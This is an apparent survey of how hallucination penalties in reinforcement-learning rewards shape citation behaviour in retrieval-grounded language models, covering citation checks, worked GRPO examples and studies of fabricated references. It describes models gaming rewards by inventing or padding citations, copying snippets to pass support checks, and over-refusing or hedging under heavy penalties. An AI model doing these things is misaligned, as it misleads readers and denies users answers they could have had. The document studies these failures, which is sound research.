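# Hallucination penalties in reward functions for retrieval-grounded language models: how heavy negative weights shape citation behaviour

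## Background: cited answers and the rewards that train them

A retrieval-grounded language model answers questions from documents that it receives or searches for. It usually ends each statement with a marker, often a number in brackets, that points to the supporting document. The model may cite a document that does not exist, or a real one that does not contain the information attributed to it. Developers can train against such errors with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A hallucination penalty is a negative term in that score, applied when an answer contains an invented citation or, in some designs, a false statement.

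The size of the penalty matters because a model can avoid it not only by citing real documents, as the designers want, but also by refusing to answer, answering vaguely or leaving out citations. Much of the evidence on which of these happens comes from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Some of it comes from question answering without retrieval or citations.

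### From a question to a cited answer

The simplest arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program, the retriever, compares the question with a collection of texts and returns the closest passages. The system numbers these passages and puts them in the model's prompt with the question and some instructions. The model then writes an answer and puts passage numbers after its sentences. Gao, Yen and colleagues built the ALCE benchmark around this arrangement in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), using Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of about 100 words.

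Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, used a typical prompt, under which the model must rely only on five numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" when the passages fall short. Retrieved passages often do fall short. On ASQA, one of ALCE's three datasets, the top five covered only 56.8% of the required answers.

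Ordinary RAG forms its one query from the question alone. This works poorly for a question about the birthplace of a film's director, which takes one search to find the director's name and a second, using that name, to find the birthplace. A search agent writes its own queries as it goes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) treats *Search-R1* (2025) as the reference recipe. In *Search-R1*, the model generates text until it has written a query between two special strings. The surrounding program then pauses the model, runs the search, inserts the results into the text and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches its step limit.

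Deep research agents run the same kind of loop over many searches and produce long reports. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) presents DR Tulu-8B, an open model that chooses at each step whether to think, call a tool, cite or answer. Its tools let it search the web, read whole web pages and search scientific papers.

Researchers trained models to show their sources well before these agents appeared. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to browse the web and required it to collect references so people could check its answers more easily. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that supported its answers with quotations from pages found through Google Search. People compared pairs of answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and its predictions served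 as the reward.

GopherCite always generated an answer, but a separate rule replaced it with "I don't know" when a second model's score fell below a threshold. When the threshold was set to let through answers to 70% of a filtered set of Google search questions, raters found more than 90% of those answers plausible and supported. Some later reward functions score abstention during training, so that the model itself is trained to decide when to abstain.

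### Three kinds of citation error

A fabricated citation points to a source or document ID that does not exist. An unretrieved citation points to a real document that the model never received in that session. An unsupported citation points to a document that the model received but that does not back the claim.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *HERALD*, an audit of reward functions for search agents, state the first two definitions in terms of sets. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the IDs of all documents in the collection, $E$ the IDs that the searches returned, and $C$ the IDs that the answer cites. For a citation $c$ in $C$:

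- $c$ is fabricated if $c \notin \mathcal{P}$;
- $c$ is unretrieved if $c \in \mathcal{P}$ and $c \notin E$.

No citation can be both, and a program can check for either case using the collection's index and the session log, without reading the documents. Support is harder to establish because it requires comparing the claim with the passage. Gao and colleagues did this with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. From its judgments they computed citation recall (roughly, the share of claims that have the support they need) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims).

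The open web has no complete list of documents, so the test for fabricated citations there is indirect. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, counted a web address as hallucinated if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, held no copy of it. By that test, 3–13% of the addresses cited by ten commercial models and agents, all now superseded, were hallucinated. The share that failed to load was higher, at 5–18%, because it also included real pages that had since gone offline (link rot).

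Unsupported citations look considerably more common. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected 112,000 responses from ten search-augmented models and had a judge model compare each citing sentence with the page it cited. In 30.6% of 761,495 citations, the sentence distorted the source or had no basis in it. The two figures come from different questions and different models, so the comparison is rough. The judge model could also assess only pages that the crawler could fetch, so the count excludes invented addresses. Still, a penalty for nonexistent sources alone probably misses most of the bad citations that readers see.

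A model can report a passage exactly, cite it properly and still be wrong because the passage is wrong. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) call such answers "faithfully wrong" in *CTRL-RAG*. GopherCite had the same problem on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Documents often supported its answers, but raters seldom judged them truthful. Conversely, a model can remember a correct answer from its original training but attach a worthless citation to it.

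A model may cite a passage that supports its claim without having used that passage to produce the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model generates an answer first and then finds a passage to match it. Khan and Bhuyan tested for it by copying four words of a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking the question again. On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries, an untrained 7-billion-parameter baseline moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0% of claims, although the original source was still in the prompt.

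They ran the same test on three search agents built from that baseline with rewards for correct final answers. The agents did no better than the baseline, and one did slightly worse. The test could only detect changes of about seven percentage points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. Because all the models received the same five passages, the result covers how they cite but not how they search. Designers who want better citations therefore have reason to reward them explicitly.

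### How reinforcement learning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The current model samples several answers to a training question, and a verifier, which may be a simple program or another language model, gives each answer a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with new questions. For a search agent, each sample is a rollout, the whole sequence of reasoning, queries, retrieved passages and final answer. *Search-R1* excludes the retrieved text from the update because the model did not write it.

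The most common algorithm in the work on citation rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to one question and measures each against the others. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, while Jayadas and colleagues used groups of five. When the reward judges only the finished answer, every token in it receives the same advantage. If an answer has nine sound citations and one invented one, training therefore pushes all ten in the same direction.

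Most versions of GRPO also include a KL anchor, a term that penalises the model for drifting from its starting version. The term's weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in Jayadas and colleagues' experiments. *ReAG* (2025), a system for answering questions about images, omits the term on the ground that it restricts exploration too much.

The formula subtracts the group's average reward, so the model learns only from reward differences within a group. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a group of two answers, an abstention and a hallucination. If a correct answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, both answers score −1 and both advantages are zero, so this group does not train the model to abstain rather than hallucinate. If abstention earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the hallucination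 −1.

### A reward with several parts

The reward in *Search-R1* has a single part: 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not. Rewards that also cover citations are usually weighted sums. A general form is

$$R = w_a\,a + w_s\,s + w_f\,f - \lambda\,h$$

Here $a$ measures whether the answer is correct, $s$ whether the citations support their claims, and $f$ whether the output follows the required format. The variable $h$ equals 1 if the answer contains a fabricated citation and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Tan and colleagues describe the usual reward for RAG models with a similar formula, which adds terms for citing the right documents and for correctness, and subtracts one for length or repetition.

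Rewards used in practice tend to have more terms. The base reward that Liu and colleagues audited weights answer quality at 1.15, grounding in evidence at 1.05 and output constraints at 0.30. It deducts for tool use, invalid actions, length and a general measure of rule-breaking. They also tested adding deductions of 1.0 for a fabricated citation and 1.2 for an unretrieved one.

When the parts of a reward are added, a correct answer can offset the penalty for an invented source if $\lambda$ is small. Some designers multiply instead. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) multiplies its citation reward by the fraction of cited IDs that match retrieved snippets. One bad ID among five cuts that factor to 0.8, and even an answer whose IDs are all invented scores no lower than zero on this part.

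### One question, five answers

A small example makes the effect of $\lambda$ visible. The question is "In what year did the Forth Bridge open?", and the retriever returns three passages. P1 is about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge near Edinburgh, and gives its opening date as 4 March 1890. P2 is about the neighbouring road bridge, which opened in 1964, and P3 is about the collapse of the Tay Bridge in 1879. The model samples five answers:

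- **A**, correct and properly cited: "It opened in 1890 (P1)."
- **B**, correct with an invented source: "It opened in 1890 (P7)."
- **C**, wrong with an invented source: "It opened in 1882 (P7)."
- **D**, heavily hedged without citations: "It probably dates from the later nineteenth century, though accounts may differ."
- **E**, an abstention: "Not enough information."

For illustration, correctness is worth 0.6, citation support 0.3 and format 0.1, so a fully satisfactory answer earns 1. An abstention earns 0. An answer gets the format points if it makes a claim and every claim carries a marker of the right shape. "P7" has the right shape even though no such document exists. Correctness requires the exact year, so D earns nothing for it.

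| Answer | Reward, fabrication term 0 | Reward, fabrication term −2 | Advantage, term 0 | Advantage, term −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, cited | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| B: correct, invented source | 0.7 | −1.3 | +0.82 | −0.83 |
| C: wrong, invented source | 0.1 | −1.9 | −0.63 | −1.41 |
| D: hedged, no citation | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | +0.43 |
| E: abstention | 0 | 0 | −0.87 | +0.43 |

With no fabrication term, B earns 70% of the full reward, and training reinforces it. A model that invents a source loses only the 0.3 points for support, which it would also lose by citing nothing. Even C, which is wrong and cites an invented source, scores higher than an abstention because of its tidy format.

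A term of −2 gives B and C the lowest rewards, as the designer intended. It also lowers the group's average from 0.36 to −0.44. D and E still receive 0, which is now above average, so training makes both the vague answer and the refusal more likely. E is an over-refusal because P1 contains the date, so the model could have answered the question. A still has the largest advantage, and a model that often produces answers like A will mainly learn to produce more of them.

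The penalty in this example is also narrow, because $h$ registers only documents that do not exist. An answer that gave the right year but cited P2 would make an unsupported citation, and one that cited a real document outside the three passages would make an unretrieved one. Both answers would earn 0.7 whether the fabrication penalty were 0 or −2.

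## Why models invent citations and what it costs

A model may invent a citation because it does not know a real one, or because its training rewarded answers that looked sourced without anyone checking the sources. Both causes can be present at once, but they call for different fixes. Larger models and better retrieval should steadily remove the problem if missing knowledge is the only cause, but if rewards contribute, a more capable model trained on the same rewards may keep inventing sources.

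### Missing knowledge

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining leads to false statements even if the training text contains no errors. Its proof relates generating text to the easier task of telling valid statements from plausible errors.

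Suppose a test contains valid statements and randomly chosen errors in equal parts. The model takes the test by labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of the test that it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ the share of its own output that is false. Then

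$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ compares the total probability the model gives the statements it labels valid with their total probability in the training distribution. Both corrections are often small, because wrong statements can far outnumber valid ones (each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones) and pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. A model that often fails to distinguish true statements from false ones must therefore often write false ones.

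A model can learn spelling from patterns, but not arbitrary facts such as birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur only once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Bibliographic details are probably more like birthdays, since a paper's topic does not determine its second author or page numbers. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier version of this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which opens with the example of non-existent article titles.

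Models also seem to fill gaps in invented references with whatever appeared most often in their training data. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that model-written references favour highly cited papers more strongly than human-written ones do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* and found a similar bias. Real researchers credited with non-existent titles had 68.8% more publications than the authors in comparable real citations.

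Early results also fit this explanation. Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations, while the stronger GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Retrieval reduced the problem further but did not eliminate it. In a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, commercial legal research tools that searched a case-law database still hallucinated 17–33% of the time. All of these systems are now out of date.

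But a model that lacks a reference could say so. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Missing knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain why models invent references.

### Rewards for guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but a response that admits ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

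Developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models partly by such scores, so the scores can shape a model even if it never trains on the tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained more and made far fewer errors.

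The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four of the strongest models then available. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Errors and accuracy both fell for all four models. A developer who compared the versions by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard.

Search raises $p$ for many questions, but when it returns nothing useful, a guess still has a higher expected score than an abstention. If errors lose points, guessing has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence is above a certain threshold.

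This argument applies to citations only if we also assume that graders seldom check whether a source exists. Someone comparing two answers can see at a glance that one has three references and the other none, but would have to search for each reference to find out that all three are false. If the grader skips the searches, an invented reference scores as well as a real one and better than leaving the reference out. The assumption is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues' proof is about right and wrong answers and does not establish it. Their analysis also does not show how much fabrication comes from incentives and how much from missing knowledge.

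### An attempt to separate the two causes

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate explanations for invented citations by experiment. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measurable stand-in for a goal while doing worse at the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks sourced. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

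The study used 900 questions from US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. Each domain had 100 questions of each of these types:

- **known-real**, where suitable sources exist and are widely cited;
- **obscure-but-real**, where a source exists but has only 2 to 49 citations, so a model has probably not memorised it;
- **unanswerable**, where no suitable source exists and any citation offered must be false.

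The obscure questions were the most important part of the design. A model that fabricates only because it lacks knowledge should treat them much like the unanswerable ones, since it cannot give a true reference for either. Naboulsi predicted that if rewards caused the fabrication, it would rise most steeply on the obscure questions during training.

Twelve openly released checkpoints (saved versions of a model) answered every question. They came from three families, with 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each family included a base checkpoint, which had only been pretrained, and three checkpoints from post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and then uses people's or programs' judgements of its output. None of the models could search, so the results bear only indirectly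 on retrieval-grounded models.

Naboulsi put each question in four ways. The first prompt, the neutral one, gave only the question. The second added a request for at least two academic citations. The third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a long answer without mentioning sources, as a control for length, because a longer answer has room for more citations even when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

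Database lookups confirmed some of the citations, and a judge model with web search examined the rest. An answer counted as fabricating if it contained at least one invented citation. The estimated rates were:

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points, the largest effect in the study. Length explains only part of this effect. In post-trained checkpoints, asking for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication than asking for a long answer.

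The base figures are low because base models rarely cite anything, not because they are cautious. Only 5.3% of answers from the 13-billion-parameter base model contained a citation, against 76% of answers from its final release. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the 47.8-point difference shrank to 41.5. One of the three, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, going from 48% of answers to 72%. The rise in post-trained models held up, but the fall did not occur in every base model.

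Fabrication also rose during post-training. On obscure questions it went from 4.8% of answers at the base stage to 56.7% at the end. It rose on the other questions too, and the registered prediction of a steeper rise on obscure ones failed. Each stage of post-training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, and the extra factor for obscure questions was only 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The twelve-checkpoint design had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, so it could well have missed one. The fifteen-checkpoint version had an 83% chance, and its estimate of the extra factor was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

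Most of the rise had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which copies examples and uses no reward, so rewards do not easily explain it. They might still have contributed indirectly if the people who wrote or selected the examples preferred answers with sources, but the study could not test that.

In a further experiment, Naboulsi simulated a careless grader by training a simple model to compare answers by surface features, such as the number and format of their citations, without checking that the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52%, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations. A grader of this kind rewards the number of citations, so it would favour the models that fabricate more.

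Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is a possible but unproven explanation. Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that follows a request for sources without being able to look any up will produce false ones even if no reward ever favoured them. Proving that reward hacking is the cause would require changing a reward during training, but Naboulsi only compared existing checkpoints. The absolute rates are also uncertain, and less trustworthy than the differences between conditions. In a hand-checked sample, the judge caught 78% of the fabrications, and 22% of the citations it called fabricated were not. Naboulsi did all the hand labelling alone.

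### A reward that pays for citations

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did change the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, by GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward ignored whether the answer was right:

$$R = 1.0\,\tilde{c} + 0.7\,\tilde{l} + 0.3\,\tilde{w}$$

Here $\tilde{c}$, $\tilde{l}$ and $\tilde{w}$ are the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in the answer, each measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three.

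The model produced more of what the reward favoured. Citations rose about tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609 per answer, and legal terms rose by a similar factor. The average answer grew from 107 words to 193. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, the level of a coin toss, to 0.072.

Almost all of that fall came from answers that never reached a verdict. The prompt required the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", which 90% of its answers did before training and only 10.9% did afterwards. The roughly 35 answers that still gave a verdict were right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 answers are too few to show that the model's legal ability survived. The reward penalised brevity, giving a bare "Answer: Yes" about −1.1, while the average answer in the second half of training scored about 1.0.

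Sahoo and Shenk caution that their 256-token cap on answers may have cut off the verdict, which had to come last. The reward kept increasing with length beyond what fits under the cap, and answers averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training. The model may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may have run out of room. Running the trained model again with a higher cap would help show which happened, since this cannot be determined from the experiment.

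The experiment also does not show that the extra citations were false. Sahoo and Shenk extracted 12 case names from a smaller set of answers and checked only whether they had a plausible form, which all 12 did. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times and looks like a stock phrase, but "Shoe v. Washington" is probably the real case *International Shoe v. Washington*, which their extraction program had truncated. They used one model, one training run and one set of weights, so they could not separate the effect of the citation term from that of length.

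The experiment does show that a model will readily produce more citations when it is rewarded for their number. Naboulsi's results suggest that many citations written from memory will be false. Neither study observed an unchecked reward leading to a rise in invented sources, so that link remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

### Invented references in published research

The best measure of how many invented references reach readers comes from science, where large indexes of published work make checking possible. Zhao and colleagues took references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint sites arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They searched for each reference's title in two large indexes, cleaned up the titles they couldn't find, and searched Google Scholar for those still missing.

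Some real references always fail such a search because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. The audit therefore used the failure rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted the later excess, without labelling individual references as invented. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the total for 2025 would be 146,932 hallucinated citations across the four collections.

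The baseline matters because unmatched references alone are a poor measure of fabrication. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) rechecked his earlier audit, which had found no match for 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers. Most of those failures came from the software that read the PDFs. Working from the papers' source files, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Subtracting a baseline removes errors of this kind as long as they stay constant over time. Zhao and colleagues, however, regard their figure as a lower bound because they looked only for non-existent titles and forgave misspellings.

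A separate audit by Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University found the same upward trend, with fabricated references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). It found far fewer fabricated references in total, a little over 4,000 among 97.1 million. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, notes that the group verified only references with a DOI or PubMed ID. This is one likely reason for the smaller total, since an invented reference may well have neither.

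These figures describe what authors published after any checking they did, so they are not error rates for any model. They also do not distinguish between models that could search and models that wrote from memory. Language models are still the likely cause. On arXiv, fields with more signs of machine-assisted writing also had more missing references (a correlation of 0.44).

### The cost to readers

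Readers take a citation as a sign that a claim has support elsewhere, so an invented one misleads them. Invented citations also tend to appear among genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase in unmatched references came mainly from papers in which no more than a tenth of the references failed to match, so a reader who checks two or three may find them all genuine. On arXiv, senior authors whose papers contained hallucinated citations had published 62% less than comparable authors, and people new to a field are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar.

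Editors and moderators miss most of these references too. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation. In the 2,241 bioRxiv preprints they followed into journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published version. In medicine, fabricated references often appear in review articles that shape clinical guidelines, as The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, warns that later authors can summarise and cite one unreliable paper until it becomes part of a field's apparent consensus.

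A reader who looks up an invented reference may not realise that the work doesn't exist. Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite, even if it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there that match no real publication. Such an entry can lead a careful reader to believe that the work exists but is hard to obtain, and it can also mislead automated checks.

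Proving that a source does not exist takes much more work than confirming that it does. One search can find a real paper, but a failed search may mean only that the index is incomplete or the title slightly wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, an automated title search left 239 entries unmatched. The study counted a reference as hallucinated only after repeated manual searches had failed and some of the reference's details had proved false. For *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe judged it impractical to check all of the roughly 740,000 citations from six conferences by hand, so they examined only the suspicious ones.

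Fabricated citations are arguably worse than unsupported ones because they give the reader no document to compare with the claim. Unsupported citations may still do more damage overall, since they seem to be more common and are harder to detect. The audits count references without measuring the harm each kind causes, so the case for treating fabrication as worse rests on reasoning rather than measurement.

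A reader may need several searches to discover that a reference is false, whereas the developer of a retrieval-grounded model can usually catch it by automatically checking the reference against the session log.

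## How a citation is checked and scored

A program can check three things about a citation: whether the source exists, whether the model retrieved it during the session, and whether it supports the claim. The first two are mostly lookups, while the third needs a language model.

Each check also makes mistakes. These matter more as the penalty grows, because the model loses more points when a verifier wrongly rejects a real citation.

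### Does the source exist?

In a fixed collection, the program looks up the cited ID and returns yes or no. When the model writes out a full reference, the program has to search for it. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation verifiers, includes a language model that does this with search tools. It receives a reference in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographic records, and looks for warning signs such as a future year or placeholder authors. It then looks up the DOI or searches for the title and authors. It outputs a label, "valid" or "hallucinated", with a confidence between 0 and 1 and a short reason. Another version calls a tool that compares the record with the bibliographic databases CrossRef, DBLP and Semantic Scholar.

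Naboulsi's lookups alone agreed with human labels on just 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because databases are incomplete. They also could not show whether a real work supported the claim. Naboulsi therefore sent the 31,980 citations that the lookups had labelled fabricated or unverifiable to the judge model with web search. The judge's verdict replaced the first label only if it was definite. Citations that the lookups had confirmed skipped this stage, a shortcut that had worked on earlier data but failed on the study's own, so Naboulsi had to amend it.

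Developers must also decide how much of a reference may be wrong before it counts as fabricated. Naboulsi treated a real work with the wrong year or venue as real, but counted a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. In training, a rule like this determines whether a small error receives no penalty or the full one.

Even a perfect existence check accepts any real source, whatever it contains and whether or not the model retrieved it.

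### Did the model retrieve it?

The second check compares the citations with the session log. In DR Tulu, each snippet that a search returns has its own ID, and the model wraps each sourced claim in a tag containing that ID. Let $I$ be the set of IDs that the answer cites and $S$ the set of IDs in the log. Shao and colleagues compute the valid share

$$v = \frac{|I \cap S|}{|I|}$$

and set it to 0 if the answer cites nothing.

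Fabricated and unretrieved citations both fail this check, so a developer who wants to penalise them differently also needs the collection's index, as in the checks that Liu and colleagues audited.

References written out as text need a matching rule. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, trained one model to write peer reviews of computer science papers and another to write the authors' replies. Their check accepts a reference only if its title and preprint number match a single record in the search log.

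Systems also differ in what they let a model cite. The agent in *DR.CREDIT* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sees short excerpts in its search results and can open the pages they come from. Its instructions allow it to cite only pages it has opened successfully.

In *ATTRICITE* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model reads a passage from a published paper and searches for the work the passage cites. Its final answer must be a paper that it has retrieved and that Semantic Scholar can identify. This rules out invented papers before any reward applies, and the reward depends only on the final choice of paper.

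Looking up an ID in a log is unlikely to produce errors, but the program never reads the document, so a model that has retrieved fifty passages can cite any of them for any claim and pass.

### Does the source support the claim?

Checking support takes several steps. Shao and colleagues' program first splits the answer into claims and collects the snippets that each one cites. A judge model then compares every claim $c$ with its snippets and returns two scores:

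- **Recall, $r(c)$**, is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. The score is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
- **Precision, $p(c)$**, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.

The program combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, known as F1:

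$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

$f(c)$ is 0 if both scores are 0. A partly supported claim with a relevant source gets 0.67. The answer's support score is $\overline{F_1}$, the average of $f(c)$ over all claims.

*DEEPRUBRIC*, whose citation reward adapts DR Tulu's, instructs its judge to call a claim fully supported if most of its information comes from the snippet. A partly supported claim may contradict the snippet on a small point. A sentence with three correct details and one wrong number could therefore score well.

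The judge also reads all the snippets for a claim together, so adding an irrelevant citation to a good one may not lower the score. Zhu and colleagues penalise irrelevant citations by taking the harmonic mean of how well the sources jointly support the claim and the fraction of them that support it individually. If one of two sources fully supports the claim and the other is irrelevant, the score is 0.67 instead of 1.

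A support check cannot detect that a source is wrong, or that the model wrote the claim before finding the passage. It can also encourage copying, since a sentence taken word for word from a snippet is always supported by it. Shao and colleagues mention copying as a way to inflate citation precision. Their system writes new grading criteria during training, including negative ones that can discourage such behaviour.

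This check is by far the slowest of the three. Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 of their 4,000 training steps because citation quality had levelled off and the judge calls greatly slowed training. Citation quality later fell, and they switched the reward back on at step 3,350. This was a single run in which other things were also changing, but it suggests that a model's citations may get worse once training stops rewarding their quality.

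### Four citation rewards

Four recent systems combine these checks differently:

| Source | Citation score | Place in the total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | $0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,v$ | An auxiliary term beside the score for content |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | $0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,q$ | Weight 0.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | $0.6\,s + 0.4\,v$ | Weight 0.15 |
| Su and colleagues | ±1 for matching inline citations to the reference list, and −1 if any reference is missing from the search log | Added at full value |

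Here $s$ is Zhu and colleagues' support score and $q$ is *DEEPRUBRIC*'s score for citation format:

$$q = v\,m\,(0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n)$$

The factor $m$ is the share of cited claims longer than a few words, which stops the model from attaching citations to fragments. The score $d$ measures how evenly the citations spread through the text, and $n$ rises with the number of valid sources, up to six.

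The first three rewards give no credit for an invalid ID, but they do not penalize it. A heavy penalty is therefore one of several designs, and it is not the standard one for research agents of this kind.

An invented citation can still cost the model something under these rewards. Suppose an answer makes five claims, each with one citation, and four of the citations are sound while the fifth is invented. If the judge finds no support for the fifth claim, Shao and colleagues' formula gives:

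- $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.80$ for the answer as written;
- $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.88$ if the model keeps the claim but drops the invented citation;
- $1.00$ if it drops the claim too, or finds a source that supports it.

Leaving out an invented citation raises the citation score by only 0.08 compared with including it. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, where the citation score has a weight of 0.2, this adds about 0.015 to the total reward. Differences in the report's content, which has a weight of 0.5, can easily outweigh that.

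Su and colleagues give an answer +1 if its inline citations match its reference list exactly and −1 otherwise, then deduct a further 0.6 for duplicate entries and 0.3 for numbers out of order. This part of the reward measures only the answer's internal consistency, so a model can invent a paper and still earn the +1 if its inline citations match its reference list.

The references are compared with the search log. If even one is missing from the log, the whole answer loses 1 point, however many of the others are sound. Su and colleagues call this a severe penalty, arguing that one fabricated reference destroys the credibility of a whole review. But the penalty is no larger than the reward for consistent numbering, and the total reward for reviews averaged nearly 4 late in training.

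The reviewing model started from a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, larger than most models in this field. Its average score on the log check rose from −0.82 to 0.86 after training. The paper states only the deduction, but the average could not be positive unless a list with no untraceable references earned a reward, presumably +1. If so, the share of reviews with no untraceable references rose from about 9% to 93%.

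The model learned to match its inline citations to its reference list within about 100 training steps, whereas the log score improved slowly over most of the 800-step run. Su and colleagues attribute the difference to consistent numbering being easier to learn, since it follows a fixed pattern, unlike grounding.

The gain is large, but Su and colleagues did not train a version without the deduction, so its contribution is unknown. A real paper cited from memory also fails the log check, so the low starting score does not mean that the untrained model invented papers in nine out of ten reviews.

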